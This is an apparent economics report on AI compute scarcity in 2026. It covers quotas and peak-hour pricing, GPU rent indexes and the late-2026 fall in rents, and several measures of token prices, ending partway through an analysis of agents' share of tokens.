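On May 6, Anthropic announced a deal for all the capacity of a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 NVIDIA GPUs. It also lifted the peak-hour reduction and doubled the five-hour limits for Claude Code, its coding agent, on paid plans. A week later it raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50 percent, and the increase lasted until July 19, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026). Subscribers' monthly bills did not change as a result.

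Google also warns in its help pages that limits on its Gemini models may change because of capacity constraints, and OpenAI's help pages explain that free ChatGPT limits vary with system conditions. tokenkarma has a reason to stress the problem because it sells a tool for tracking such limits, but its *Peak Hours and Usage Limits* (2026) quotes the companies' own pages.

A quota rations capacity partly as a price does. A subscriber with a limited allowance will save it for the tasks that matter most and drop the least valuable ones. But a quota can't move chip time from one person to another. If one subscriber runs out while fixing an urgent fault and another has allowance left for idle experiments, they have no way to trade.

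Sellers therefore began to charge the heaviest users by the token. OpenClaw, a popular open-source tool, lets people run agents around the clock, and some did so on $20 Claude subscriptions. In April, Anthropic pushed this use towards API billing and paid add-ons, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). That month, OpenAI switched business customers of Codex, its coding agent, from per-message to per-token charges. Windsurf, a coding tool, had adopted daily and weekly quotas in March, with extra use available at API prices. Quotas with paid extra use suit a shortage because light users keep a predictable bill, while heavy users must decide whether each additional task is worth its cost.

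### Prices that change with the hour

Demand for AI models peaks during working hours, but a host has the same chips at night. Suppose it can serve 100 units of work by day and 100 by night, and customers want 140 by day and 60 by night. At a single price, the host turns away 40 units by day and has room for 40 more at night. It could raise the price until daytime demand fell to 100, but the same increase would cut night-time demand proportionally, to about 43, and the host would serve only 143 units. If it instead charges more by day than by night and 40 units move to the night, it serves all 200 with the same chips.

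DeepSeek has gone furthest in varying prices by time of day. Chen reported that it offered night-time discounts in early 2025 because daytime demand was straining its servers. In the summer of 2026 it announced that prices for its V4 models would double at peak hours and stay the same the rest of the time. The Next Web (2026) compared the plan to Uber's surge pricing. When there aren't enough GPUs to serve everyone at once, a surcharge moves some requests to quieter hours.

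The increase that took effect on August 16 was much larger. Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, reported that the price of a million V4-Pro output tokens rose from $0.87 to $3.96 at peak hours and $1.98 at other times. The price for V4-Flash, the smaller model, rose from $0.28 to $1.32 and $0.66, so even off-peak prices more than doubled. DeepSeek said it wanted "to allocate resources more reasonably", which fits charging twice as much at peak hours. The increase at all hours may also have another cause, since Rai notes that the company was raising money and preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors usually want to see profits.

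Peak hours are 9 a.m. to noon and 2 to 6 p.m. in Beijing on weekdays, about a fifth of the week. A customer who needs 10 million output tokens from V4-Pro pays $39.60 during those hours, or $19.80 by waiting until evening. Someone labelling photographs will probably wait. Someone whose customers are expecting an answer will pay the higher rate, whereas a peak-hour quota might have prevented them from getting the tokens. DeepSeek (2026) presented the new rates as a way to schedule work more flexibly. Other Chinese model companies were also changing how they charge because tokens ran short at busy times, according to Sina's *大模型企业词元定价模式变了你的AI账单要变了* (2026).

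However, a price timetable fixed in advance can manage predictable demand but not a sudden rush. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* also lists a cap on how many requests a customer can have running at once (500 for V4-Pro and 2,500 for V4-Flash), which protects the servers from demand that DeepSeek can't predict.

Anthropic's March promotion applied the same principle by doubling subscribers' allowances in quiet hours instead of changing the price. This halved the cost per token for anyone who used the full allowance. But most subscribers don't use that much, so the promotion gave them no new reason to move their work to the evening.

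### Buyers who barely react to price

In the spring of 2026, SemiAnalysis argued that buyers hardly responded to price increases, which would make rationing by price slow and painful. It put the return on AI tools at five to ten times their cost and described demand as "relatively inelastic (for now)". On this view, GPU rents could rise a long way before customers cut back. Some customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for Blackwell GPUs on AWS's spot market, where Amazon sells spare capacity at a variable price.

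A high average return doesn't prove that demand is rigid, though, because customers cut their least valuable use first. Suppose a company has ten tasks that each cost $100 a month in tokens and bring in $110, $130, $150, $180, $230, $300, $500, $700, $1,000 and $1,700. The total is $5,000, an average return of five times the cost. If the token price doubles, the four tasks worth less than $200 cost more than they bring in, so the company drops them. It then buys 40 percent fewer tokens, which is an elasticity of about 0.74. SemiAnalysis may still be right that few buyers had reached that point by the spring, since a company that has just begun to use agents will start with its most profitable tasks.

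This reasoning fits startups less well, because they can spend investors' money on chips for years before any customer pays. Roman Chernin, a co-founder of Nebius, told a panel run by The Information that in an earlier shortage startups signed three- or four-year contracts without knowing whether they would still exist. Such buyers respond to their investors' expectations and the fear of having no chips at all.

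If demand barely responded to price, with an elasticity of 0.2, the formula implies that the same growth rates would require prices to rise about 220-fold. Actual increases were far smaller, with rents on one-year H100 contracts rising about 40 percent in the five months to March 2026. This is partly because chips produced more tokens and partly because sellers used queues and contract terms instead of raising prices. Buyers probably also respond more later in a shortage than in its early months, because it takes time to test a smaller model or rewrite software that wastes tokens.

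Fear of shortage can add to demand. A company that expects chips to be unavailable next year rents more than it needs this year, and every such contract makes chips scarcer for others. Some AI developers seem to have done this. In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, brokers describe startups quietly looking for someone to take over their capacity. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic was giving back chips and SpaceX was cutting its rents by the end of November 2026. Long minimum contracts make over-renting worse because a customer who must commit for three years has to guess its needs that far ahead. Subletting helps because a company with idle servers can earn money by passing them to someone who will use them.

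### Rich buyers and valuable uses

Price measures what a buyer is able and willing to pay, which can differ greatly from how much good the work does. A university laboratory studying a rare disease may be unable to pay $3 an hour for chips that an advertising firm will rent for $12, even though the laboratory's work would do more good. The $8,200 in the three-group example counts only what buyers would pay, so it would be the same if the publishers were hospitals with small budgets.

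The higher price also redistributes money. When the rent rises to $3, the software firms in that example gain about $1,050 an hour compared with a lottery at $2, while the shops lose about $24 and the publishers about $414. The neoclouds collect another $1,000. The total gain is large enough to compensate the shops and publishers, but nobody compensates them.

In 2026 the startup Krea, which makes image-generation software, tried to rent more servers and at first couldn't reach sales staff at some cloud companies. When the companies responded, they quoted sharply higher prices and demanded a three-year commitment. Krea eventually rented several hundred Blackwell chips for 32 percent more than before, Digital Today reports. Tunguz expects companies that can raise a lot of capital or already earn strong profits to have an advantage in getting the best models.

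But the other ways of rationing often treated small buyers worse. At $4 an hour per chip, Microsoft's minimum of 1,000 Blackwell chips for a year would cost about $35 million. A startup that needs 64 chips for a month would pay about $187,000 at that rent, and about $374,000 if the rent doubled. It might be able to afford the doubled rent, but not Microsoft's minimum. Tunguz also expects developers to sell their best models through relationships to the most profitable or strategically useful customers, which small laboratories are not. Quotas treat buyers more equally, although Anthropic's peak-hour limits mainly affected people on cheaper plans.

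A more direct way to help valuable but poorly funded work is to give the people doing it money or computing credits and let them compete for chips at the market price. A laboratory with a grant can then decide whether chips are the best use of the money, and sellers don't have to judge the merits of anyone's research. Credits work less well when sellers ration by means other than price. Microsoft gives startups free credits, but like paying customers, they lose access to GPUs they don't fully use.

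## The market for rented chips in 2026

If rising prices ration scarce chips, GPU rents should climb while demand exceeds the installed supply, and stop climbing once buyers drop out or more chips arrive. Rents climbed for most of 2026, and the rent for NVIDIA's B200, a Blackwell chip, roughly quadrupled between early March and early November. Then SpaceX cut its prices, startups looked for others to take over their rented chips, and rents fell within weeks. The climb fits the theory fairly well, but the fall has several possible explanations, and published rents are enough to rule out only some of them.

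### What the rent indexes measure

The price of a GPU-hour depends on the rental terms. On-demand customers pay a posted rate that seldom changes, and they can leave at any time. On the spot market, the rate moves with demand and the seller can take the chips back at short notice. Under a contract, the two sides agree on a rate that lasts months or years, and they usually keep it private. SemiAnalysis estimates that most renting happens under contracts of at least six months.

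A contract rent reflects the spot rents both sides expect over the whole term. If spot chips cost $9 an hour today and everyone expects them to cost $5 in a year, a one-year contract should cost about $7 an hour. Contract rents therefore usually move less than spot rents, and they can be higher when buyers expect a shortage to get worse. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that some companies were paying more than the on-demand rate for long contracts to be sure of having chips later.

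Three firms publish widely quoted figures for chip rents. SemiAnalysis asks more than 100 neoclouds and customers each month what contracts cost and publishes the middle half of the answers as a range. It checks that range against actual deals, a few of which it arranges itself. Ornn's index tracks the prices of completed rentals, mostly short ones. Silicon Data publishes spot and contract rents, and a curve of the on-demand rents the market expects in future.

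SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes another measure, an hourly average of prices from many clouds and marketplaces that gives the largest cloud companies the most weight. For the H100, the average also includes the survey results. The survey and the composite index gave very different pictures of the same chip over the same months:

| H100 rent, dollars per GPU-hour | October 2025 | March 2026 |
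|---|---|---|
| One-year contract | 1.45 to 1.95 | 2.00 to 2.70 |
| On demand | 2.20 to 3.00 | sold out |
| Composite index | 2.84 | 2.80 |

The middle of the contract range rose from $1.70 to $2.35, or 38 percent, while the composite index hardly moved, probably because large clouds rarely change their posted prices. On-demand rents did not change either until February, when the chips ran out. Higher prices rationed chips in the contract market, while on-demand customers found none available.

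### Old chips that stopped losing value

Before late 2025, most people in the industry expected H100 rents to keep falling as Blackwell chips, which deliver more computing per dollar, became common. Financial analysts criticised cloud companies for assuming in their accounts that chips would stay useful for six years. But by March 2026, the midpoint of the range of rents for one-year H100 contracts had returned to its level in the second quarter of 2024. SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the rents they had agreed two or three years earlier, some until 2028.

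A shortage of new chips raises the rent of old ones because customers who can't get a Blackwell chip keep what they have. AI laboratories renewed their H100 and H200 clusters while they waited for larger Blackwell ones, so the older chips never came back to the market. This raised rents even for the A100, which NVIDIA launched in 2020. Carmen Li, Silicon Data's chief executive, said in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that neoclouds' on-demand rents for the A100, H100 and B200 had all risen 15 to 20 percent since January.

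The H200, which has more memory than the H100, rented for about $3.15 an hour on Ornn's index in late April, $1.80 less than a B200. The gap had been only $0.28 the previous November, and Tunguz (2026) interpreted the increase as a sign that older chips were losing value. They were losing value relative to the B200, but the H200's rent then more than doubled, to $6.53 by late November.

Small companies found it harder to get chips than the rise in rents alone suggests. CoreWeave raised its prices by 20 percent and its minimum term from one year to three, which together made the smallest contract a new customer could sign 3.6 times as expensive.

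### The B200 from March to November

On Ornn's index, the B200 rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April, according to Tunguz. TechNews' *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落* (2026) gives a peak of $6.11 on May 30. The late August and November 8 figures below come from working backwards from later percentage changes:

| Date in 2026 | B200 rent on Ornn's index, dollars per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| Early March | 2.31 |
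| Late April | 4.95 |
| May 30 | 6.11 |
| Late August | about 6.10 |
| November 8 | about 9.95 |
| November 24 | 9.07 |

Rents fell in June, and traders on Kalshi, a marketplace where people bet on future events, thought the B200's rent was unlikely to pass its May peak again. By November the rent was more than 60 percent above that peak, so a few weeks of falling rents are weak evidence that a shortage is over.

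Tunguz observes that every major model release since September 2025 came before or alongside a jump in B200 rents. Releases were so frequent that some were bound to coincide with rent increases by chance, but newer models tend to need the extra memory of Blackwell chips. He also found that the gap between the cheapest and most expensive B200 providers more than doubled over the same period. Some providers still charged little more for a B200 than for an H200. A buyer who knew where to look could avoid much of the increase, so prices did not allocate chips purely by how much buyers valued them.

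Nebius raised its prices by 17 to 21 percent from October 1. Silicon Data's figures for the same chip show a much smaller rise than Ornn's. According to 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, the B200 cost 28 percent more in November than in May on the spot market, 22 percent more on a 12-month contract and 14 percent more on a 24-month contract. The smaller rises on longer contracts are what one would expect if buyers and sellers thought the shortage would ease within a year or two.

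Epoch AI's growth rates implied that rents would roughly triple in a year if token output per chip also tripled. Ornn's index rose 4.3-fold in eight months. Silicon Data's spot rents would rise by about 64 percent in a year if they kept growing at the observed rate. The prediction lies between the two, but they are so far apart that this is only a weak test.

The Ornn figure probably overstates how much more most customers paid. For most of 2026, the largest laboratories and cloud companies, which could borrow more easily, took almost all new chips on contracts of up to five years. Leases shorter than three years barely traded, according to SemiAnalysis data reported in 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). The few remaining chips went to the buyers who needed them most urgently. An index of those deals measures what those buyers paid, while a developer with a five-year contract from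 2025 paid none of the increase.

### The turn in late November

The rocket company SpaceX also owns some of the largest AI data centres and rents chips to Anthropic, Google and smaller customers. On November 24, SemiAnalysis told its clients that SpaceX had cut rents for small Blackwell clusters by 20 to 35 percent, from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. According to SpaceX资讯 (2026), *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, the new rents were roughly what the big customers already paid. Until then, small customers had paid a premium to get any chips at all. A few weeks earlier, SemiAnalysis had found that rents were still rising.

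The same note reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX was offering them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour each, 23 percent below the market rent. This is weaker evidence of falling demand than it sounds, because at that price the cluster would earn about $180 million a month, or 6 percent of the $3.1 billion a month that Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX from December. A laboratory that is getting newer chips may also drop old ones without needing less compute.

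Anthropic executives told stock analysts that the company's agreement with SpaceX would not continue past mid-2027, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). Later that month, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, disputed this, saying Anthropic had told him it would very probably keep renting and wanted much more capacity. Either account could be a negotiating position. The agreement allows cancellation with 90 days' notice after early 2027, so both companies have a reason to sound as if they have other options.

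The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* then described a sudden surplus of servers. Rents on multi-year contracts for some of NVIDIA's most advanced chips had fallen 30 to 40 percent in a few weeks, as 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%* (2026) summarised the report. Eugene Cheah, chief executive of Featherless AI, said that he had just signed contracts of three to five years for Blackwell chips at 20 percent below October's average rent. These are the main measures of the fall:

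| What fell | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| B200 rent on Ornn's index | from November 8 | −9% |
| H200 rent on Ornn's index | from November 11 | −16% |
| B300 rent on Ornn's index | from mid-October | −24% |
| SpaceX's asking price, small Blackwell clusters | late November | −20% to −35% |
| B300 and GB300 contracts in SemiAnalysis' survey | October to November | −10% |
| Featherless AI's new contracts | against October's average | −20% |
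| Some multi-year contracts, reported by The Information | a few weeks | −30% to −40% |

The largest figures describe individual deals or one seller's prices. Apart from the B200's, the smallest fall was the one found by the survey of many contracts. Even a 10 percent drop would be notable, because it was the first monthly fall on record for most of these contracts. The B300, a later Blackwell chip, still rented for $10.87 an hour on Ornn's index after falling 24 percent. That is more than three times the roughly $3 an hour an owner needs to recover the cost of a new Blackwell chip.

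*Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the startups reselling spare capacity in early December included a well-known one whose AI business brought in tens of millions of dollars a month. It also reports that server makers were cutting prices and delivering faster, though less than a year earlier they had been raising prices by much more than their costs.

### Whether large clusters stayed scarce

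Musk responded to the falling indexes by saying there were now two markets. In EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), he said clusters of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive. He repeated this in December and added that SpaceX itself urgently wanted to rent GB300s to run its Grok model, but only chips that were already running.

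Training one large model spreads the work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a slow network leaves all of them waiting. A company serving many separate requests can use a few small clusters in different places. Ten clusters of 1,000 chips are therefore a poor substitute for one cluster of 10,000 for training, and small clusters can be in surplus while large ones are scarce.

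The evidence that it did so in late 2026 is mostly testimony from people with a financial interest. Musk has chips to rent out. Gavin Baker, an investment manager who bought NVIDIA shares early, said that customers seeking at least 1,024 GPUs could not find enough even when they offered more than November's rents, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026). Neither published rents for comparable large clusters. The public figures from SemiAnalysis, Ornn and Silicon Data separate rents by chip or by contract length, so they can't confirm or refute the claim.

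SemiAnalysis reported in December that buyers could secure as many as 20,000 GB300s, well above Musk's threshold, for leases starting in February 2027, and could negotiate the rent. Musk wanted chips that were already running. The two statements can both be true if large clusters were scarce in December for buyers who needed them immediately, while those who could wait two months had more choice. That would be a much milder shortage than the spring's, when customers had booked all new capacity for about the next five months.

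### Why rents fell

B300 rents peaked in mid-October, and B200 and H200 rents had peaked by November 11, before the US export rule took effect on November 19. So the rule could have started the fall only if owners expected it and began looking for other tenants early. The rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. SemiAnalysis estimates that it left about 300 megawatts of capacity in need of new tenants, or about 150,000 GPUs at 2 kilowatts each. The added supply probably made the fall steeper, since even a modest number of extra chips affects rents when few are being rented out.

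SemiAnalysis attributes the fall in rents mainly to new supply, because customers signed more contracts as rents came down. Weaker demand would usually have reduced both rents and the number of deals. An NVIDIA programme with smaller cloud companies is adding more than 600 megawatts, mostly for leases of one to three years. SpaceX is building 3 gigawatts, which it plans to put on the short-term market without signing up tenants first. Parekh reports that JPMorgan expected AI chip shipments to rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027.

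Most of those chips will arrive in 2027, but chips due in February can lower rents in November, before they can serve any requests. Customers who can wait will refuse to pay today's premium, and owners with short leases will cut their prices to sign tenants before the new chips arrive. SpaceX, which had short leases and a large delivery of new chips ahead, cut its prices early. This account's weak point is its evidence of rising volume, which comes only from SemiAnalysis, a firm that also helps arrange rentals.

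Credit became more expensive at about the right time, but it pushes rents in both directions. Most of CoreWeave's debt costs 7 percent a year, because reliable customers have already signed contracts to use its chips. By early November, buyers of its ordinary bonds wanted 15 to 16 percent, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *The Perilous State of the AI Trade*. Over five years, an $80,000 GPU has to earn $2.70 an hour at 15 percent, but only about $2.23 at 7 percent. More expensive credit therefore raises the rent that new chips need to earn and discourages building them.

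Tighter credit lowers rents in the short run only if it hits the companies renting chips harder than the companies that own them. That is plausible because startups often pay for chips with investors' money. Faisal cites a Financial Times report that even OpenAI was having trouble closing a funding round after lowering its target from $30 billion to $20 billion. If credit was the main cause of the fall in rents, companies should build fewer data centres and rents should later rise, whereas if new supply was the main cause, rents should keep falling as the chips come online. The two explanations can't be told apart until well into 2027.

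More efficient serving is a poor explanation for the timing of the turn in rents. Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis' founder, estimates that the cost of serving a model of equal quality falls about 60-fold a year (龙, *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场*). But he expects chips to stay scarce, because better models create useful work faster than companies add compute. Efficiency lowers rents only when buyers use just a little more as tokens get cheaper. Fortune (2026) reported in September that tokens were getting cheaper fast for American businesses, while rents were still climbing. Between late August and late November, B200 rents rose 48 percent while Anthropic's token prices fell 49 percent, according to Parekh. Efficiency could have caused the turn only if buyers had become much less responsive to token prices within weeks.

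High rents must have driven some customers away, since that is how prices ration chips. That would explain why rents fell first for small clusters, since SpaceX was charging small customers a quarter to a half more than large ones. But customers who leave as rents rise only stop rents from rising further. For rents to fall, customers must keep leaving afterwards, for instance because they spent the summer rewriting software to use fewer chips. In the rental figures, this delayed response looks the same as more efficient serving, and at those companies it is the same thing.

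Over-ordering can produce a sharper reversal than any of these. Suppose 100 startups need 10 chips each and the market has 1,100, which is enough for everyone. If each startup fears a shortage and tries to rent 13, together they want 1,300, rents rise, and the fear looks justified. Once they expect chips to be available, they go back to 10 each. Demand falls by 23 percent although nobody is doing less work, and the chips they had rented as insurance all return to the market at once.

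The reselling startups fit this description, particularly the one with a healthy business. However, startups also have idle chips because they train models in bursts, and brokers expect more of them to rent out their servers between training runs. SemiAnalysis also found tenants subletting parts of their clusters in early 2026, when rents were rising quickly, so subletting alone does not show a surplus. In December, though, tenants were looking for subtenants while rents were falling.

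Telling over-ordering from a real drop in demand requires knowing how many rented chips were in use, but the rent indexes record only what tenants pay. A chip that a startup rents and leaves idle adds to demand, then to supply when the startup tries to sublet it, even though the amount of AI work hasn't changed.

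## How token prices have moved as capacity has grown

While GPU rents climbed for most of 2026, the average price paid for a token on OpenRouter fell by 84 percent. Other measures of the price of AI moved differently, and a few went up, so it helps to keep four of them apart:

| Measure | What it compares | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price of a given model | the same model at two dates | closed models almost unchanged | large cuts at OpenAI and Anthropic from July, large increases at DeepSeek |
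| List price of the newest flagship | a developer's best model and the one before it | Anthropic cut its price by two thirds | OpenAI and Google charged more in spring |
| Price at fixed capability | the cheapest way to reach a given test score | fell several-fold | still falling quickly |
| Average price paid | total spending divided by total tokens | steady or falling, depending on the data | down 84 percent on OpenRouter |

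### The list price of a given model

Demirer and colleagues assembled the most detailed record of prices before 2026. They collected the prices of several hundred models from OpenRouter's website and from old copies of its pages, starting in July 2023. They also had records of the tokens that firms bought through Microsoft's Azure cloud up to June 2025. To compare models of different quality, they used an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The index combines scores from eight benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Only about half the models had an index score, but they accounted for 87 percent of the tokens.

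Sellers of closed models rarely changed prices after launch. Weighted by use, a closed model's price changed in 0.9 percent of weeks, or about once every two years. Hosts of open-weight models changed prices in 10.5 percent of weeks, or about every ten weeks, because several hosts compete to sell the same model. New versions of closed models also tended to cost the same as the old ones. For example, Anthropic launched Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

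Statistical agencies measure software prices in a similar way, by following each product from month to month. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) applied this method to 21,024 posted prices from 86 sellers. Prices fell by about 10 percent a year over 2025 and 2026, a modest decline for this market.

Larger price changes came in the summer of 2026. OpenAI cut the prices of two of its GPT-5.6 models in late July, including the 80 percent cut to Luna. Anthropic announced cuts in August, partly because open-weight rivals were so much cheaper, while DeepSeek more than doubled its V4 prices the same month.

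### The list price of the newest flagship

Many customers move to each developer's best model as soon as it comes out, and their price can rise even if no seller ever raises the price of an existing model. In May 2026, Tunguz (2026), in *The Unsustainable Subsidy*, compared the flagships of the three largest American developers:

| Developer | Flagship in May 2026 | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
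|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2 | $12 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | $5 | $25 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | $5 | $30 |

OpenAI's flagship price fell and then rose again. Google raised its price with each generation, from $1.50 to $12 per million output tokens over four generations. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 67 percent in late 2025 and kept it there, but in mid-2026 it introduced Claude Fable 5, a tier above Opus, at $50 per million output tokens, double the price of Opus 5.

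Tunguz thinks developers cut prices when they have plenty of cash and want market share, and raise them when they need better margins. The increases also came while chips were scarce, and a larger model uses more chip time per token. Outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed, because the developers don't publish the size of their models.

A flagship model's list price is also a poor guide to what customers get for their money. GPT-5.6 Sol launched at the same list prices as GPT-5.5, so if it solves problems that GPT-5.5 could not, customers get more for the same price.

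### The price of a fixed level of performance

Researchers track the price of a given level of performance by finding the cheapest model that reaches it on each date. Demirer and colleagues did this for each level of the Artificial Analysis index. The price of an input token from a model about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, fell about 1,000-fold in two years, or about 32-fold a year.

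Epoch AI found in March 2025 that the price per token had dropped between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

Prices per token can exaggerate the savings, though, because newer models often use more tokens. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore calculated what it cost to run a whole benchmark. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price for which a host sold them, and then fitted this equation:

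log(cost of running the benchmark) = a + b × performance + c × time

Between April 2024 and late 2025, the cost of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year among the models that offered the best performance for their price.

The rate of decline here also depended heavily on performance. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in advanced physics, chemistry and biology, the cost of reaching the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, Gundlach and colleagues had too few models to rule out that the cost didn't fall at all.

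Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell 47 percent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, describe a version of OpenAI's o3 that scored 75 percent on GPQA Diamond in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for $0.0004 a question. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, calls this a 725-fold decline, which works out to about 80-fold a year, much faster than Roodman's average.

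Zhu also adjusted for quality, but got a far smaller number:

| Study | What it follows | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, March 2025 | price per token at equal performance | 10- to 1,000-fold |
| Demirer and colleagues | cheapest input token from a GPT-4-class model | about 32-fold |
| Roodman | cheapest way to reach a score on five benchmarks | about 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | cost of running a benchmark at equal performance | 5- to 10-fold |
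| Zhu | posted token prices across the market, adjusted for quality | about 2-fold |

Much of the gap comes from which prices each study tracks. Roodman assumes a buyer who switches to the cheapest adequate model as soon as it appears. Zhu's index covers posted prices across the whole market, where many sellers still list old, expensive models. Gundlach and colleagues also found that prices fell more slowly, by almost a factor of two, when they included every model instead of only those offering the best value.

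The estimated rate of price decline also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Developers sometimes train models on text that contains the test questions, which makes the models look better than they are. When Zhu dropped the benchmarks suspected of this, the ranking of models stayed almost identical, but the estimated rate of decline changed by two thirds of its original value. Every estimate in the table depends on benchmark scores, so the direction of the price change is much better established than its speed.

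Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models increased the number of tokens per task faster than the price per token fell. This is compatible with Roodman's 13-fold decline. Buyers save a great deal if they use the cheapest model that can do an old job, but many spend the savings on a model that reasons for longer.

Gundlach and colleagues saw the same thing in the cost of testing models, which stayed level or rose even as the cost of reaching any given score fell sharply. *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach 2026) reports that when Artificial Analysis ran its test suite on Claude Opus 5.5 at the maximum effort setting, the model used 218 million output tokens, almost three times the median for all models, at a cost of about $10 a task. Customers choose the effort setting, and at low effort the model used about a tenth as many output tokens at the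 same list price.

### The average price paid

In Demirer and colleagues' data, the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid looked stable in 2025. It stayed close to $1 per million input tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens. Customers were buying better models for that money, since the index score of the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44.

YipitData's *What Can Nearly 2 Quadrillion Annualized Tokens Tell Us About LLM Pricing* (2026) reports a different result for the same year, a 44 percent fall in the average price per token on OpenRouter between July and December. Caching probably explains part of the difference. Demirer and colleagues had no historical data on cache discounts, so they counted repeated text at the full input price, while YipitData used what customers actually paid. But YipitData also attributes the fall to cheaper models from xAI and Z.ai, which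 should have lowered both averages, so caching does not explain all of the difference.

Four sources cover 2026, each with a different group of buyers:

| Source | Buyers it covers | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | paying users of its marketplace | early January to late November | −84% |
| Silicon Data | a broad sample from marketplaces and hosts | late May to November 21 | −69% |
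| Ramp | American businesses buying from OpenAI and Anthropic | late February to October | −48% |
| YipitData | large cloud customers and OpenRouter users | January to May | −6% |

YipitData's figure is small partly because it stops in May. The large firms in its cloud panel were paying about the same as in January and were moving towards the most expensive models. Developers on OpenRouter had already reduced the average price they paid by 15 percent by the end of March.

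Silicon Data's index began in December 2025 and nearly doubled before it fell:

| Date in 2026 | Index, dollars per million tokens |
|---|---|
| Late May | 2.07 |
| Early July | about 1.70 |
| August 31 | 0.97 |
| Late October | about 0.95 |
| November 14 | 0.79 |
| November 21 | 0.65 |

Silicon Data describes its *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* as the price of a million tokens weighted by actual use, across more than 300 models. The index adjusts the data to a common mix of input and output and a common request length, which may explain why it rose in the spring while OpenRouter's average was already falling. Customers were moving to more expensive models, which pushed both figures up, but they were also sending longer requests made up mostly of cheap input, which pulled down OpenRouter's average but not the adjusted index.

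The index's name has misled people. In June, Fortune (2026) cited the index as evidence that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. But the index tracks spending per token, so its doubling meant that buyers were paying twice as much for each token. Total spending may well have grown too, but the index doesn't measure it. 财联社's *token支出指数较5月份高点大幅下跌近20%* (2026) likewise cautioned against reading the index's later decline as proof that AI services were getting cheaper.

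Ramp, a company that manages business spending, tracks what its customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic. Its index peaked at $1.22 per million tokens in late February and had fallen 48 percent by October (Phillips, 2026, *The AI boom has a new complication*). The index leaves out other developers, so customers who left for open-weight models can't have caused the fall directly. The causes must be lower list prices, more caching, or a move to cheaper models from the same two companies.

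There is some evidence for that last cause. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that the most advanced models' share of use on Ramp fell from 53 percent in early August to 45 percent by September. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told her that employers were setting cheaper models as the default for their staff. Over the same weeks, the average price customers paid fell 38 percent to 48 cents for OpenAI and 22 percent to 90 cents for Anthropic.

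Ramp's data are also incomplete. Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, points out that corporate card data miss contracts that large firms sign directly, as well as purchases through cloud companies, which bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue. The buyers missing from Ramp look much like those in YipitData's cloud panel, and the prices those buyers paid had not fallen by May.

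### How an average falls when no price changes

Suppose the market has two models, a large one at $5 per million tokens and a small one at $1. In January, customers buy 50 million tokens of each. By December the average price has halved, and there are two quite different ways that this could have happened:

| | Large model, million tokens | Small model, million tokens | Spending | Average price |
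|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 50 | 50 | $300 | $3.00 |
| December, if customers add new uses | 50 | 350 | $600 | $1.50 |
| December, if customers switch | 12.5 | 87.5 | $150 | $1.50 |

With both sellers' prices unchanged, if customers keep buying what they bought before and put new, less demanding work on the small model, spending doubles and the large model's seller loses no revenue. If customers switch to the small model instead, that seller loses three quarters of its revenue.

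OpenRouter's figures look more like the case of new uses. Spending there grew 8.4-fold from January to late November, and closed models still receive nearly three quarters of it. Their revenue there must therefore have grown at least about sixfold, even if they had received every dollar in January. Many customers surely switched to open models, but new work more than made up for the revenue closed models lost.

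Much of the new work came from agents. In early January, agents on OpenRouter paid more per token than people did, $1.00 per million against $0.82. By November they paid less than a third as much as people. Over roughly the same period, agents' share of all tokens rose from 19 to 79 percent. A rough calculation separates the effect of their growing share from the effect of the lower prices. It treats every customer who isn't an agent as paying the human price:

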